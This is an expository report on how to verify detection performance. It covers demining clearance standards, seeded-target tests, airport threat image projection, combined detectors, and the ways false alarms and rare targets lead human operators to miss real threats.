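The current International Mine Action Standards (IMAS), as quoted by Keeley, define land as cleared when the team has removed or destroyed all specified explosive hazards to a specified depth. Read literally, this requires a miss rate of zero, which nobody can demonstrate. Officials can instead check whether the team made "all reasonable effort". According to UNMAS's advisory note *All Reasonable Effort (ARE)* (2021), a team has done so when committing more resources would be unreasonable relative to the expected results. Each country's mine action authority decides what that means locally by setting the minimum clearance depth, the smallest item that teams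 must find and the evidence they need before declaring land free of mines.

Residual risk is the danger that remains after all reasonable effort. The note gives several reasons why explosives remain. Surveyors may not have suspected the area, perhaps because they never asked the women or children who knew about it. The equipment may have been unable to detect an explosive, a landslide may have moved it, or a deminer may have made a mistake. The note therefore requires countries to keep a permanent service, often within the police or emergency services, to deal with later finds. A country that doesn't plan for this service has not made all reasonable effort.

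Effort includes deciding where not to dig. A guide from the Geneva International Centre for Humanitarian Demining (GICHD, 2011) reported that only 2 per cent of the 292 square kilometres cleared in 15 programmes had been contaminated, so most of the deminers' work had gone into searching safe ground. Land release, now in use, is meant to avoid this. *Amendments to the IMAS Land Release Series* (2014) describes three outcomes. Authorities cancel land when interviews, records and other research turn up no evidence of mines, reduce the suspected area after physically investigating the ground, and have teams clear what is left.

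A revised land-release standard, IMAS 07.11, took effect in January 2026, replacing two earlier documents. In UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers* (2026), people who had worked on the standard explain the changes. Land now qualifies for release when the evidence meets the national authority's criteria, regardless of which activity produced that evidence. The standard also accepts data from properly tested remote sensors, such as cameras on drones. James Cowan, who runs the demining charity HALO Trust, called the standard "a permission structure" for acting on evidence instead of fear. His organisation had shrunk from about 11,500 staff to 7,500 in less than 18 months, so he had reason to want fewer hectares searched by hand.

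The judgement of whether a team made enough effort also determines who is responsible when a mine is found later. GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* compares the rules in four countries. In Jordan, liability passes to the government once it formally accepts the land. Lebanon does not hold a team liable if an investigation finds that it followed the process, and treats the remaining risk as tolerable. In Laos, a team that did not meet the national standards must clear the land again, and any further liability depends on other laws. Mozambique's authority accepts no residual liability, so demining organisations there may still face claims.

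These rules let an official check effort at the handover, using maps, logs and inspection reports, whereas a missed mine may stay hidden for decades. People who fear blame for every later explosion also do worse work. Keeley reports that surveyors were so afraid of declaring mined land safe that they drew suspected areas large enough to make their surveys nearly meaningless. If following the procedure protects surveyors from blame, they can draw the boundary where they think it is.

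But a team can follow every rule and still leave the land as dangerous as careless work would, if its detector doesn't respond to the local mines. The same effort may also leave more mines in iron-rich soil than in sand. The word "reasonable" has no fixed meaning either. GICHD's *Residual Risk Management* described what counts as all reasonable effort in surveying as "currently unclear". A government short of money could call almost any remaining danger residual. Algeria found previously unknown mined areas after declaring its clearance complete. It regards what remains as residual and has neither a current treaty deadline nor a national strategy for it, according to Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance*. Algeria may be describing its problem fairly, but the label alone doesn't show that.

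Keeley objects that survey and clearance have to meet different standards, although the farmer runs the same risk on either kind of land. To decide how far to search beyond the last known mine, he suggests that a team measure the distances between the items already found and search out to six standard deviations from their mean. If the distances follow a bell curve, the chance of an item lying farther out is well below one in a million. But that figure depends on the extreme tail of the curve, where there are no finds to check it against. If the distribution is unknown, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees only that no more than 1 in 36 distances lies beyond six standard deviations. Keeley calls for an analysis of real finds first, and excludes places where someone laid one or two mines to harass people.

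An effort standard is more useful for assigning blame than for establishing safety. To establish safety, an authority has to know what share of mines the prescribed effort finds.

### Why inspecting cleared land proves little

The obvious check is to search part of the land again. Inspectors typically covered 5 or 10 per cent when Trevelyan wrote. At his upper limit for mine density, a one-hectare field contains one mine. An inspector who never overlooks a mine has a 10 per cent chance of finding it by searching a tenth of the field, and must search 90 per cent of the field for a 90 per cent chance. Ten hectares at the same density contain ten mines, so searching about a fifth of the land gives a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one. At Trevelyan's lower limit, however, ten hectares contain only one mine, so the inspector would again have to search 90 per cent of the land.

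The inspector often uses the same kind of detector as the deminers and is likely to miss the mines they missed. *Hazards and quality control in humanitarian demining* (2018) finds that the standard sampling plans for cleared land are not always the best when the costs of sampling and rejecting land are considered.

Trevelyan's solution was a seeded test, in which testers plant harmless targets in the minefield before or during clearance and count how many the deminers find. Because the testers choose the number of targets, they do not have to search for something extremely rare.

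The number of targets follows from the formula that required 299 known mines for a threshold with no misses in the previous section. To exclude a miss rate of m with confidence 1 − α, the team must find all of n targets, where

n ≥ ln α / ln(1 − m)

For a miss rate of 1 per cent and 90 per cent confidence, this gives

ln 0.1 / ln 0.99 = 229.1

or 230 in whole targets.

| Miss rate to exclude | Targets at 90% confidence | Targets at 95% confidence |
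|---|---|---|
| 1% | 230 | 299 |
| 0.4% | 575 | 748 |
| 0.1% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Showing that a team met the old UN standard would therefore have taken about 750 targets, all of them found.

Trevelyan wrote that a team which finds all of 200 randomly scattered targets has covered 99 per cent of the area, with 90 per cent certainty. This slightly overstates the certainty. A team that covers exactly 99 per cent has a 0.99^200, or 13.4 per cent, chance of finding all 200, so the confidence is 86.6 per cent. At 90 per cent confidence, finding all 200 shows that the miss rate is below about 1.14 per cent. The difference hardly matters in a field, but it would matter in a contract that specified 1 per cent.

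A test that permits no misses can also fail good teams. A team that misses only 0.5 per cent of targets, half the permitted rate, has a 32 per cent chance of finding all 230. The tester can allow one miss by planting 388 targets instead. But if a team misses one of 230, the tester can't add more targets until the total looks acceptable, because the confidence level holds only if the number of targets and the permitted misses were fixed in advance.

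An authority can convert the test result into a density of missed mines. If a team clears 50 mines from one hectare, and a seeded test has excluded a miss rate above 1 per cent, the expected number left in that hectare is at most about 0.5, which is within Trevelyan's range. The authority needs this density to judge the land, as well as the miss rate to judge the team.

### Planting targets in minefields and baggage

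To avoid walking into a minefield to plant targets, Trevelyan proposed throwing them from lanes that deminers had already cleared, five to seven metres at a time, every day or two as the work advanced. Each target would be a small piece of metal with a stamped number, in a plastic case the colour of the ground. A computer program would choose the positions, and the deminers would not know the number or location of the targets. A deminer who found one would mark the spot with a green flag, and a supervisor would record the target's number and position. The resulting map would show whether the team had found the targets in the right places and the right order.

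Targets lying on the surface measure coverage, because they are easy to detect and missing one usually means that nobody swept that patch. To find out how deep the detector reaches, Trevelyan wanted a second group of 40 to 50 targets, buried at various depths in ground that the team had already cleared and would check again. That may be enough to show roughly the depth at which detection becomes unreliable, but not to establish a low miss rate. Even finding all 50 would only just exclude a miss rate of 4.5 per cent at 90 per cent confidence, so a team that passed the coverage test could still be missing one deep mine in 25.

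Trevelyan expected deminers to make fewer mistakes if they heard about a missed target the same day rather than weeks later from an inspector. The results could also settle arguments about whether commercial firms work too fast or charities too slowly. The method was a proposal, and he said it still needed controlled field trials with several organisations.

For years, airports have used threat image projection, which inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's real bag. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the threat was artificial, and the screener examines the bag again without the inserted image. The system records every hit and miss. Airports use these scores to decide who needs more training, and some also reward or penalise screeners based on their scores.

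In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues compared screeners' scores on projected images with their results in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Before that, it was unclear whether the scores showed how well screeners would find a real bomb. The data covered 1,199,838 projected images shown to 728 screeners at one European airport between 2015 and 2019, and 1,184 covert tests. Screeners with higher projection scores also did better in the covert tests. The odds of finding the real item were almost 50% higher for each standard deviation by which one screener's score exceeded another's.

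Screeners found 79 per cent of the real items and a higher share of the projected ones. Earlier research at an international airport had found that screeners judged about a third of projected images unrealistic, and some images stayed in the library long enough to become familiar. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener who scores 90 per cent on projected images should not be expected to find 90 per cent of real threats. With more than a million images, the random error in the average is tiny, but adding more images of the same kind would not correct for their being too easy.

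Comparing individual screeners takes more data than an airport might expect. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Reaching a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first impression, took about 100 images per screener. The usual advice is to reach at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, before a score affects someone's job. Reaching 0.9 required 357 images per screener in the first half-year and 728 in the last, when no screener saw that many. The requirement grew because average scores had risen to around 90 per cent, leaving little room for the best screeners to stand out. Buser and colleagues could not tell how much of the rise came from better detection and how much from familiarity with the images.

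Covert tests are more realistic, but there were only about two and a half per screener over the four years. An airport can use the covert tests to estimate how many real threats its staff miss, and the projected images to see which screeners need help and whether performance is changing. Neither this projection system nor Trevelyan's targets measure false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would get a perfect score.

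Seeding may also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The airport projected threats into about 3 per cent of bags, far more often than real bombs appear, partly because people overlook targets they almost never see. This may make screeners better at finding real bombs, but it could also teach them to relax once the system has told them that a bag contained no projected threat, as Buser and colleagues note. A deminer who expects numbered targets in today's lane may search it more carefully than a lane without them, and the test would then overstate how well the deminer usually searches.

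### How the test design changes the number

In 2007, a trial in Croatia alarmed the demining community because most of the metal detectors found significantly fewer than 100 per cent of the mines. Deminers who used the same models every day knew them to be reliable. Yvinec explains in *Testing and Evaluating Results of Research in Mine Action* that the organisers wanted to rank the detectors, which they could not have done if every detector had found every mine. They therefore buried some targets at the maximum depth the detectors could reach. The detection rates were correct for those depths but were a poor guide to how the detectors would perform in an ordinary minefield.

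The results of covert tests at the airport depended on difficulty in the same way. Buser and colleagues report that the odds of finding an item in the hardest category were about an eighth of those in the easiest. An auditor could raise or lower the 79 per cent considerably by choosing different hiding places.

Testers must also decide how close an alarm has to be to a mine to count as a detection. In metal-detector trials, the operator drops a plastic chip where the signal seems strongest. Under the usual protocol, a circle called the halo surrounds each target. Its radius is half the width of the target's metal parts plus 10 centimetres. A chip inside the halo counts as a hit, and any other chip is a false alarm. A French test used 20 centimetres for a "precise" detection and 40 for a "close" one.

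Yvinec describes a 2009 trial in which detectors found from 50 per cent of the targets in laterite, an iron-rich soil, to 90 per cent in humus. When analysts doubled the radius of the circles used for scoring, most detectors scored above 90 per cent, although the instruments, operators and chips were the same. Either the operators had detected the mines but marked them inaccurately, or they had dropped so many chips that some landed in the larger circles by chance.

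The second effect can be estimated for a mine with metal 10 centimetres across, for which the standard radius is 15 centimetres. If an operator scatters one false alarm per square metre at random, about 7 per cent of undetected mines will have a chip inside that circle. Doubling the radius quadruples the area and raises the share to about 25 per cent. A sensible radius would match the area that a deminer digs up around a signal, because a mine just outside that area stays in the ground even if the operator heard a signal from it.

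Knowledge of the answers can distort a test even when nobody intends to cheat. An operator who knows where the targets are will tend to hear signals there, and an observer who knows can accidentally give the operator hints. Yvinec therefore recommends double-blind tests, in which neither the operator nor anyone the operator meets knows the answers.

The ADE 651 was a handle with a swivelling antenna that its seller claimed could detect explosives and drugs from a distance. In a test of the device, one person packed each of 66 samples at random with either cannabis or paper, a second carried them to the test area without knowing which was which, and a trained operator pointed the device. It indicated drugs for 10 of the 26 cannabis samples (38 per cent) and 14 of the 40 paper samples (35 per cent). These detection and false alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.1, which is too small to distinguish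 from guessing in a sample of this size. The operator could circle the bag several times and nearly always confirmed the antenna's first swing. A British court convicted the seller, James McCormick, of fraud in 2013 and sentenced him to ten years in prison.

Blinding does not help if preparing the ground reveals where the target is. Ground-penetrating radar responds to disturbed soil, so when a tester has recently buried a mine, the radar may detect the digging. A mine that has lain undisturbed for twenty years has no freshly dug soil around it to detect.

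A realistic trial should vary the type of mine, the depth, the soil and the operator, but each added condition leaves fewer targets per condition. For a detector that finds two out of ten mines at one depth, Yvinec gives a confidence interval of 3 to 56 per cent for the true detection rate. Even ten out of ten is not conclusive, because a detector that misses a quarter of such mines would still find all ten about 6 per cent of the time. Elaborate designs can spread a limited number of runs across many conditions, but they are vulnerable to lost runs. In one that Yvinec describes, with three detector models and four operators for each, losing one run would mean discarding 17 others to keep the comparison fair.

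A published detection rate is therefore hard to use without the test's target depths, halo, soil and number of targets. The soil and depths matter most to a buyer, who cannot calculate how the instrument would have performed in different ground, although they can recalculate a confidence interval.

### Combining independent detectors

No single tool, in the Norwegian report's view, can provide the quality of clearance that land needs. It recommended passing several different tools over the same ground, each of which finds only 80 to 90 per cent of the mines. If their errors are independent, the miss rates multiply. Three tools that each miss 15 per cent leave

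0.15 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0034

of the mines, so together they find 99.7 per cent, slightly more than the old UN standard required. Three tools at 80 per cent reach 99.2 per cent and three at 90 per cent reach 99.9 per cent. Each extra tool multiplies the miss rate by the same fraction but only adds its own operating cost, which is why the report wanted researchers to look for cheap, moderately good tools that differ from existing ones.

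For the tools to be independent, the second must find 85 per cent of the mines that the first missed. This is a demanding condition because those mines are not typical. They may be deeper, contain less metal or lie under thicker vegetation. Suppose that each tool finds 85 per cent of all mines, but that 2 per cent are undetectable to every tool and the tools are independent only for the rest. Testing the tools one at a time would not reveal that they share this blind spot.

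| Tools used | Detection rate if independent | Detection rate if 2% of mines are undetectable to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| 2 | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| 3 | 99.7% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 98.0% |

Because the tools share a blind spot, their combined miss rate cannot fall below 2 per cent, however many are used. The fourth tool barely reduces it.

Such blind spots are common in demining. Rabie and Basto (2026), in *Land Release Research Agenda*, write that metal detectors have trouble with mines that contain very little metal and cannot detect those that contain none. The detectors typically reach about 30 centimetres, and some countries require clearance to depths at which they no longer work reliably. Floods and shifting sand can bury mines deeper still. Radar can find plastic, and it detects small mines at depths of 30 to 50 centimetres in good soil, but its reach is much shorter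 in wet clay. Both could miss a plastic mine 60 centimetres down. Dogs and rats respond to the smell of explosives, so they should miss mines for different reasons than a metal detector does. But intact thick casings release hardly any vapour, and wind, heat and fatigue affect the animals.

The multiplication also requires that the team dig whenever any one tool responds. In many detectors with two sensors, however, the metal detector finds a signal and the operator then uses the radar to decide whether to ignore it. Yvinec points out that radar used this way can reduce false alarms but cannot find a mine that the metal detector missed. If each sensor independently finds 85 per cent of mines and both must respond, the pair finds only 72 per cent.

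Digging wherever any tool responds increases the number of false alarms. Three independent tools that each flag 10 per cent of harmless spots together flag 27 per cent of them. Requiring the tools to agree can save much digging on suitable ground. Rabie and Basto put the false alarms of ordinary metal detectors at up to 100 for each mine, and those of combined metal and radar detectors at about 40 in coarse, dry soil. In less favourable soil the combined detectors may still produce between 100 and 1,000, and they can cost ten times as much as ordinary metal detectors.

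To check for a shared blind spot, a tester has to run both tools over the same planted targets, without letting either operator see the other's marks, and count the targets that both miss. If each tool finds 85 per cent of the targets and their misses are independent, both should miss about 23 of 1,000 targets. With the blind spot in the table, they would both miss about 37. With only 200 targets, the expected numbers are about five and seven, too close to tell apart. The targets must also include whatever the tools are blind to. Trevelyan's numbered pieces of metal would show whether a team had swept the whole field, but a team could find them all and still miss every mine that contained no metal.

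## Why operators ignore true alarms

Detector tests count a mine or bomb as found when the alarm sounds, but the item stays where it is until somebody acts. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of dangerous items and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of harmless ones. Among 100,000 items, 100 of them dangerous, it raises 90 true alarms and 4,995 false ones. Its positive predictive value, the share of alarms that are true, is 90 out of 5,085, or 1.8 per cent, so the operator faces about 56 false alarms for each true one. Of the 94,915 items that raise no alarm, ten are dangerous, or about one in 9,500.

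An operator who dismissed every alarm would be right 98 times in 100 but would let through all 90 dangerous items the machine had found. By the cost rule, dismissing them is a mistake for anyone who thinks one miss is worse than about 56 false alarms, and nearly everyone who searches for bombs must think so. But operators see the alarms one at a time, and almost every one turns out to be false.

### Compliance and reliance

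Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguish compliance (acting on an alarm) from reliance (trusting the absence of one). *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty* (Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2022) measured both in baggage screening. Compliance was the share of images with an alarm that the screener called dangerous, and reliance was the share without an alarm that the screener called safe. The loss of compliance that follows many false alarms is called the cry-wolf effect, after a 1983 book by the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz.

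False alarms mainly reduce compliance, the operator's willingness to act on an alarm, because operators encounter them only when responding to alarms. Each false alarm lowers the share of alarms that are true, so investigating the next one is less likely to reveal a threat. Misses happen only when the detector gives no alarm, so an operator who learns of one has a reason to search unflagged images more carefully, which reduces reliance on the absence of an alarm. On this account, a low threshold leads operators to doubt alarms but trust the detector when it gives none, and a high threshold does the opposite. Misses are also harder to learn from, because a screener who opens a flagged bag discovers a false alarm within minutes, whereas nobody opens an unflagged bag.

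The evidence that false alarms reduce only compliance and misses reduce only reliance is mixed. In a 2007 study of students, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley found that false alarms reduced both, while misses seemed to reduce only reliance. Perhaps people who have stopped believing a machine's alarms pay less attention to the machine altogether.

The 2022 experiment found that harder images changed both compliance with alarms and reliance on their absence, even though the software's error rates stayed the same. It tested 98 professional screeners on bombs hidden in laptops and other electronic devices. One group saw each device alone in a tray, and the other saw it inside a packed bag, which made the image harder to read. For both groups, the software flagged 12 of the 16 bombs and also flagged 34 harmless images. Screeners acted on 58 per cent of the true alarms when the device was in a tray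 and 46 per cent when it was in a bag. They passed 60 per cent of the unflagged bombs in trays and 82 per cent of those in bags.

The researchers had told these screeners the machine's detection and false alarm rates and given them 56 practice images with feedback. The screeners' answers to a questionnaire about trust did not correlate significantly with either compliance or reliance.

Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners struggled to recognise true alarms in the packed bags. The averages also fit the explanation that screeners could tell true alarms from false ones equally well for bags and trays, but were more reluctant to stop a packed bag. They acted on 13 per cent of the false alarms for trays and 8 per cent of those for bags, which gives a d′ for telling true alarms from false ones of about 1.3 in both groups. With only 12 true alarms per screener, the data can't show which explanation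 is right. In either case, compliance measures more than trust, because a screener who stops a flagged bag may have recognised the bomb without any help.

### Three explosives detectors in a simulated checkpoint

In an experiment published in 2020, David Huegli, Sarah Merks and Adrian Schwaninger directly varied the errors made by explosives-detection software. *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), a newsletter from CASRA, the Swiss research centre that ran the experiment, describes it in full. In the experiment, 122 airport screeners searched simulated X-ray images of cabin bags for guns, knives, complete bombs and bare explosives. A complete bomb has a detonator, a trigger, a power source and usually wires, which trained screeners learn to spot. A bare explosive has none of these parts and often looks like a harmless organic mass. The software drew a red frame around anything that might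 be explosive, and the screener decided whether the bag needed a further search.

The researchers wanted to know which measure of a machine's reliability best predicts its value to the operator. They compared accuracy (the share of all images that the machine classifies correctly), d′ and the positive predictive value. Each screener worked with one of three simulated machines. In the table, d′ and accuracy are calculated from the other figures using the standard formulas, assuming that about 9 per cent of the images contained explosives, as the predictive values imply.

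| | Current machine | Machine with fewer false alarms | Risk-based machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 86% | 60% | 21% |
| False alarm rate | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Accuracy | about 81% | about 92% | about 88% |
| d′ | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Compliance with all alarms | 28% | 48% | 32% |

The risk-based machine represents an airport that uses the current machine on only a quarter of its bags, chosen by passenger and flight risk. It misses four out of five explosives but is still more accurate than the current machine, because most bags are harmless and it rarely flags those. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide for a buyer. The two machines with the higher d′ helped screeners much more with bare explosives, which screeners found hard to detect unaided.

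The screeners acted on alarms at almost exactly the rate at which the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. If 30 per cent of alarms are true and a screener acts on a random 30 per cent of them, she stops 30 per cent of the flagged explosives, whereas acting on every alarm would stop them all. The screeners did better than this random screener because they acted on true alarms more often than on false ones.

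Screeners' scepticism about alarms did little harm with complete bombs. They were confident about these and found between 79 and 88 per cent of them, whichever machine they had. But with the current machine, they ignored about half of the true alarms on bare explosives, and so found fewer of these than the machine alone would have. An earlier study, using machines that show the bag from only one angle, found a similar cry-wolf effect.

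The same scepticism reduced delays, because screeners cleared most of the current machine's false alarms. They stopped about as many harmless bags with that machine as with the other two, and only slightly more than with no machine. Some countries let screeners overrule the alarm because few checkpoints could search 20 per cent of bags by hand.

The researchers advise that when the predictive value is below 0.5, an airport should instruct screeners to send every flagged bag for further search, or have the machine divert it automatically. Below 0.5, an alarm is more often false than true, so a screener who simply tries to be right will start dismissing alarms unless told otherwise. The cost rule gives no special role to 0.5, and when a miss is lethal, it favours acting on alarms that are far less likely to be true. According to CASRA, checkpoints can search about 5 per cent of bags this way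 without extra staff.

At a real checkpoint, the advice would apply to all three machines. Even with artificial threats and covert tests, only 1 or 2 per cent of the images a screener sees contain simulated explosives. At that prevalence, the predictive value would be between 4 and 8 per cent for the current machine and between 11 and 20 per cent for the machine with fewer false alarms. Even at the higher prevalence, a machine with an 80 per cent detection rate would need a false alarm rate of about 1.6 per cent or less to reach a predictive value of 50 per cent. CASRA expects scanners based on computed tomography to bring the false alarm rate below 5 per cent, a large improvement that would still leave most alarms false.

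### People miss rare targets without any machine

The cry-wolf effect depends on an unreliable alarm, but people searching without an alarm also miss more targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed this in 2005 with images somewhat like those at a baggage checkpoint. Their observers missed 7 per cent of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when one image in a hundred did. WBUR (2011) reported an illustration from one of Wolfe's talks, based on similar experiments. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 X-rays of bags containing weapons when they are mixed into a pile of 40, and eight or nine when they are mixed into a pile of 1,000.

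Wolfe's explanation is that searchers have two thresholds of their own, one for how much evidence they need before calling something a target and one for how long they look before giving up. When targets are rare, they need more evidence and give up sooner.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's readiness to report one fell by about 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect. Their d′ did not change reliably, so they had moved along their ROC curve. Under the cost formula, the threshold should also rise when targets are rare, but where a miss is lethal, the high cost ratio should hold it down.

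The laboratory results may exaggerate the effect. The shift was about one standard deviation larger when observers learned after every image whether they had been right. Radiologists seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker. A deminer gets it every time he digs, but only for the signals he investigates. Smaller studies also reported larger shifts, possibly because journals favoured striking results. Caruso and colleagues could use fewer than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the rest lacked the necessary data.

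Most of the experiments set the prevalence of rare targets between 2 and 5 per cent, well above that of cancer in a screening clinic. The shift grew as the gap between the two prevalences widened, so people may miss extremely rare targets even more often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a computer game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. Some of that gap may reflect what the rare items looked like. But if the frequency of each kind affects detection, a screener could be good at finding threats in general and still miss an unusual bomb.

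### Does the effect hold for professionals?

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that observers who missed rare targets were seeing them but pressing the wrong key. Twenty young adults searched 1,400 displays for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and food. Half could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Displays with a tool | Missed, no corrections allowed | Missed, corrections allowed |
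|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When people could correct their responses, the differences in miss rates between the three prevalences were no longer statistically significant. People who press "no target" hundreds of times do it almost automatically, and many notice the tool a moment too late. Fleck and Mitroff doubted that this happens to radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, compared with under three seconds in their experiment. They also cited a large 2003 study by David Gur and colleagues in which prevalence had no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease.

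That study is weaker evidence than it looks because it measured the area under the ROC curve, which stays the same if readers merely become less willing to report a finding. When Gur's group reanalysed the data in 2008, readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that suggests such a shift.

In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested in a hospital whether radiologists miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of 14 radiologists, which raised the prevalence only from about 0.3 to 1 per cent. Each image went to one radiologist. Nine months after this phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 images in a single session, knowing that it was a study. The radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 per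 cent in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

Hasty keystrokes are an unlikely explanation for this, and rarity may be only part of it. If the radiologists had only become less willing to recall women, their d′ would have been the same in both settings. The published rates give a d′ of about 1.8 in the session and 1.4 in the clinic. A change in willingness alone would have cut false alarms from 27 per cent in the session to about 10 per cent in the clinic, but the radiologists still recalled 20 per cent of the healthy women there. With 50 healthy cases, the difference could be due to chance. It could also come from interruptions or other differences between a working day and an experiment. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary prevalence alone, because radiologists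 would notice at once if half of their patients had cancer.

Other results are mixed. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare lesions even among novices, though its task was fairly easy and errors were few. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which Wolfe and colleagues gave newly trained airport screeners five sets of bags, only the fourth of which contained many threats. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, where threats were rare again. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined. Professionals probably do miss more targets when targets are rare, but nobody can yet say how many real cancers or bombs they miss as a result.

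The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies in the laboratory, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. Detection increased only when long stretches of rare targets without feedback were broken up by short bursts of frequent targets with feedback. This also increased false alarms.

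Using software to filter out normal mammograms would help little, as Wolfe has pointed out, because cancers would still be rare among the rest. In his example, quoted in *Mammography Study* (Hall, 2025), 4 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software removes half of the mammograms, all of them normal, which raises the prevalence among the rest from 0.4 to 0.8 per cent. To reach 2 per cent, the prevalence at which Fleck and Mitroff's uncorrected observers missed nearly a third of the targets, the software would have to remove 80 per cent of the mammograms without removing a single cancer.

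An alarm works like a much stronger filter, and the prevalence of real targets among the items it flags is its positive predictive value. In the example that opened this section, that value is 1.8 per cent, so an operator who checks those alarms is still searching for rare targets. The cry-wolf effect and the rare-target effect both make her more likely to dismiss a true alarm.

### How a lower threshold can let more bombs through

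A short formula combines the machine's detection rate with the operator's behaviour:

system detection = h·c + (1 − h)·u

Here h is the machine's detection rate, c is the share of true alarms that the operator acts on, and u is the share of unflagged dangerous items that the operator finds. The term h·c is the share of all dangerous items that the machine flags and the operator acts on. The other term is the share that the operator finds without an alarm.

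The 2022 experiment supplies all three values. With devices in trays, h was 0.75, c was 0.58 and u was 0.40, so

0.75 × 0.58 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.535

The machine flagged 75 per cent of the bombs, but the machine and screener together found about 54 per cent. When the bombs were in packed bags, screeners caught 46 per cent of those the machine flagged and 18 per cent of those it missed, which comes to 39 per cent of all the bombs. An airport that searched every flagged bag would have found at least 75 per cent in either case.

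An engineer who tests only the machine sees h and will want to raise it. The invented detector with a d′ of 2.56 shows the danger of doing so. Its two thresholds come from the first table in this report, and the values of c and u are also invented.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Machine's detection rate, h | 90% | 98% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 30.5% |
| Compliance with true alarms, c | 80% | 60% |
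| Operator's detection rate in silence, u | 40% | 40% |
| System detection | 76.0% | 59.6% |

Out of 1,000 dangerous items, the machine flags 900 at both thresholds. The operator acts on 720 of these alarms at the higher threshold but only 540 at the lower one, a loss of 180, because three times as many false alarms have made her sceptical. The lower threshold also flags 80 dangerous items that the higher one does not. The operator finds 32 of these unaided and acts on 48 when they are flagged, a gain of 16. The machine flags the remaining 20 items at neither threshold, and the operator finds eight of them in both cases. Lowering the threshold therefore reduces the machine's misses by 80, but she and the machine together miss 164 more dangerous items.

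Compliance doesn't have to fall as far as 60 per cent for the lower threshold to be worse. In this example, a drop from 80 per cent to below about 77 per cent is enough. A fall of about three points in compliance cancels an eight-point gain in the machine's detection rate, because compliance affects every item the machine flags and the new threshold affects only a few.

If u stays the same, the lower threshold finds more dangerous items when

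h₂ × (c₂ − u) > h₁ × (c₁ − u)

where the subscript 1 marks the higher threshold and 2 the lower one. The condition is easiest to meet when the higher threshold misses a lot, since there is then much to gain. Moving from a detection rate of 50 per cent to 90 per cent, with u at 40 per cent, would be worthwhile even if compliance fell from 80 to 63 per cent. It is hardest to meet near the top of the ROC curve, where each extra detection brings the most false alarms.

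Operators are also less likely to stop complying with alarms that they can check for themselves. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025), 99 screeners looked for ordinary bombs, which they recognise well, with a machine that flagged 75 per cent of them. The screeners found between 90 and 93 per cent of the bombs, so even if they acted on every true alarm, they must have found at least 60 per cent of those the machine missed. Of the machine's 80 alarms, 48 were true, compared with 12 out of 46 in the 2022 experiment. The difficulty of the bombs and the predictive value of the alarms both differed between the two studies, and either could explain the better result. Graded alarms, which show how strong the evidence is, are one attempt to help operators with the harder cases.

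If a rule removes the operator's discretion and staff search every flagged item thoroughly, c is close to 1 and the formula becomes h + (1 − h)·u. Lowering the threshold then increases detection, unless u falls sharply or the extra searches overload the staff. A fall in u is quite possible, because dangerous items become rarer among the unflagged ones as the machine improves, so operators expect to find fewer there. The fall does limited damage when h, the machine's detection rate, is high. In the invented example, an operator who stopped looking at unflagged items altogether would reduce system detection by less than one percentage point if h were 98 per cent, and by ten points if it were 75 per cent.

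The 2020 experiment shows how much detection could improve if staff had to search every bag the machine flagged. On bare explosives, screeners using the current machine ignored about half of its true alarms, so the system's detection rate was roughly 0.43 + 0.14u, where u is the share of explosives missed by the machine that screeners find themselves. The machine with fewer false alarms detects fewer explosives, but if staff searched every bag it flagged, the system's detection rate would be 0.60 + 0.40u, which is higher for any u. Searching every bag flagged by the current machine would find still more, but the checkpoint would have to search a fifth of its bags.

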